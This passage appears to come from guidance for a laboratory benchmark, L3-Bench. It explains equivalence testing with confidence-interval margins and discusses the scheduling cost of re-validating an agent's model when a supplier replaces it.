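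After an intended change, L3-Bench requires the whole confidence interval for the difference between the old and new versions to lie within margins set in advance. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test may miss a large difference. If a laboratory accepts a change in yield of up to three percentage points in either direction, an interval from −2 to +1 passes. An interval from −5 to +4 includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but the interval is too wide for the margins and the laboratory needs more runs.

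Changing one component at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a new fault, but the final combination still needs testing. Repeated testing can take a long time. If a supplier replaces its model every 90 days and each version needs 60 days of read-only operation, the agent spends two thirds of its time unable to act. The operator can keep an older version for longer if the supplier allows it, or design the system so that fewer safety claims depend on the model.
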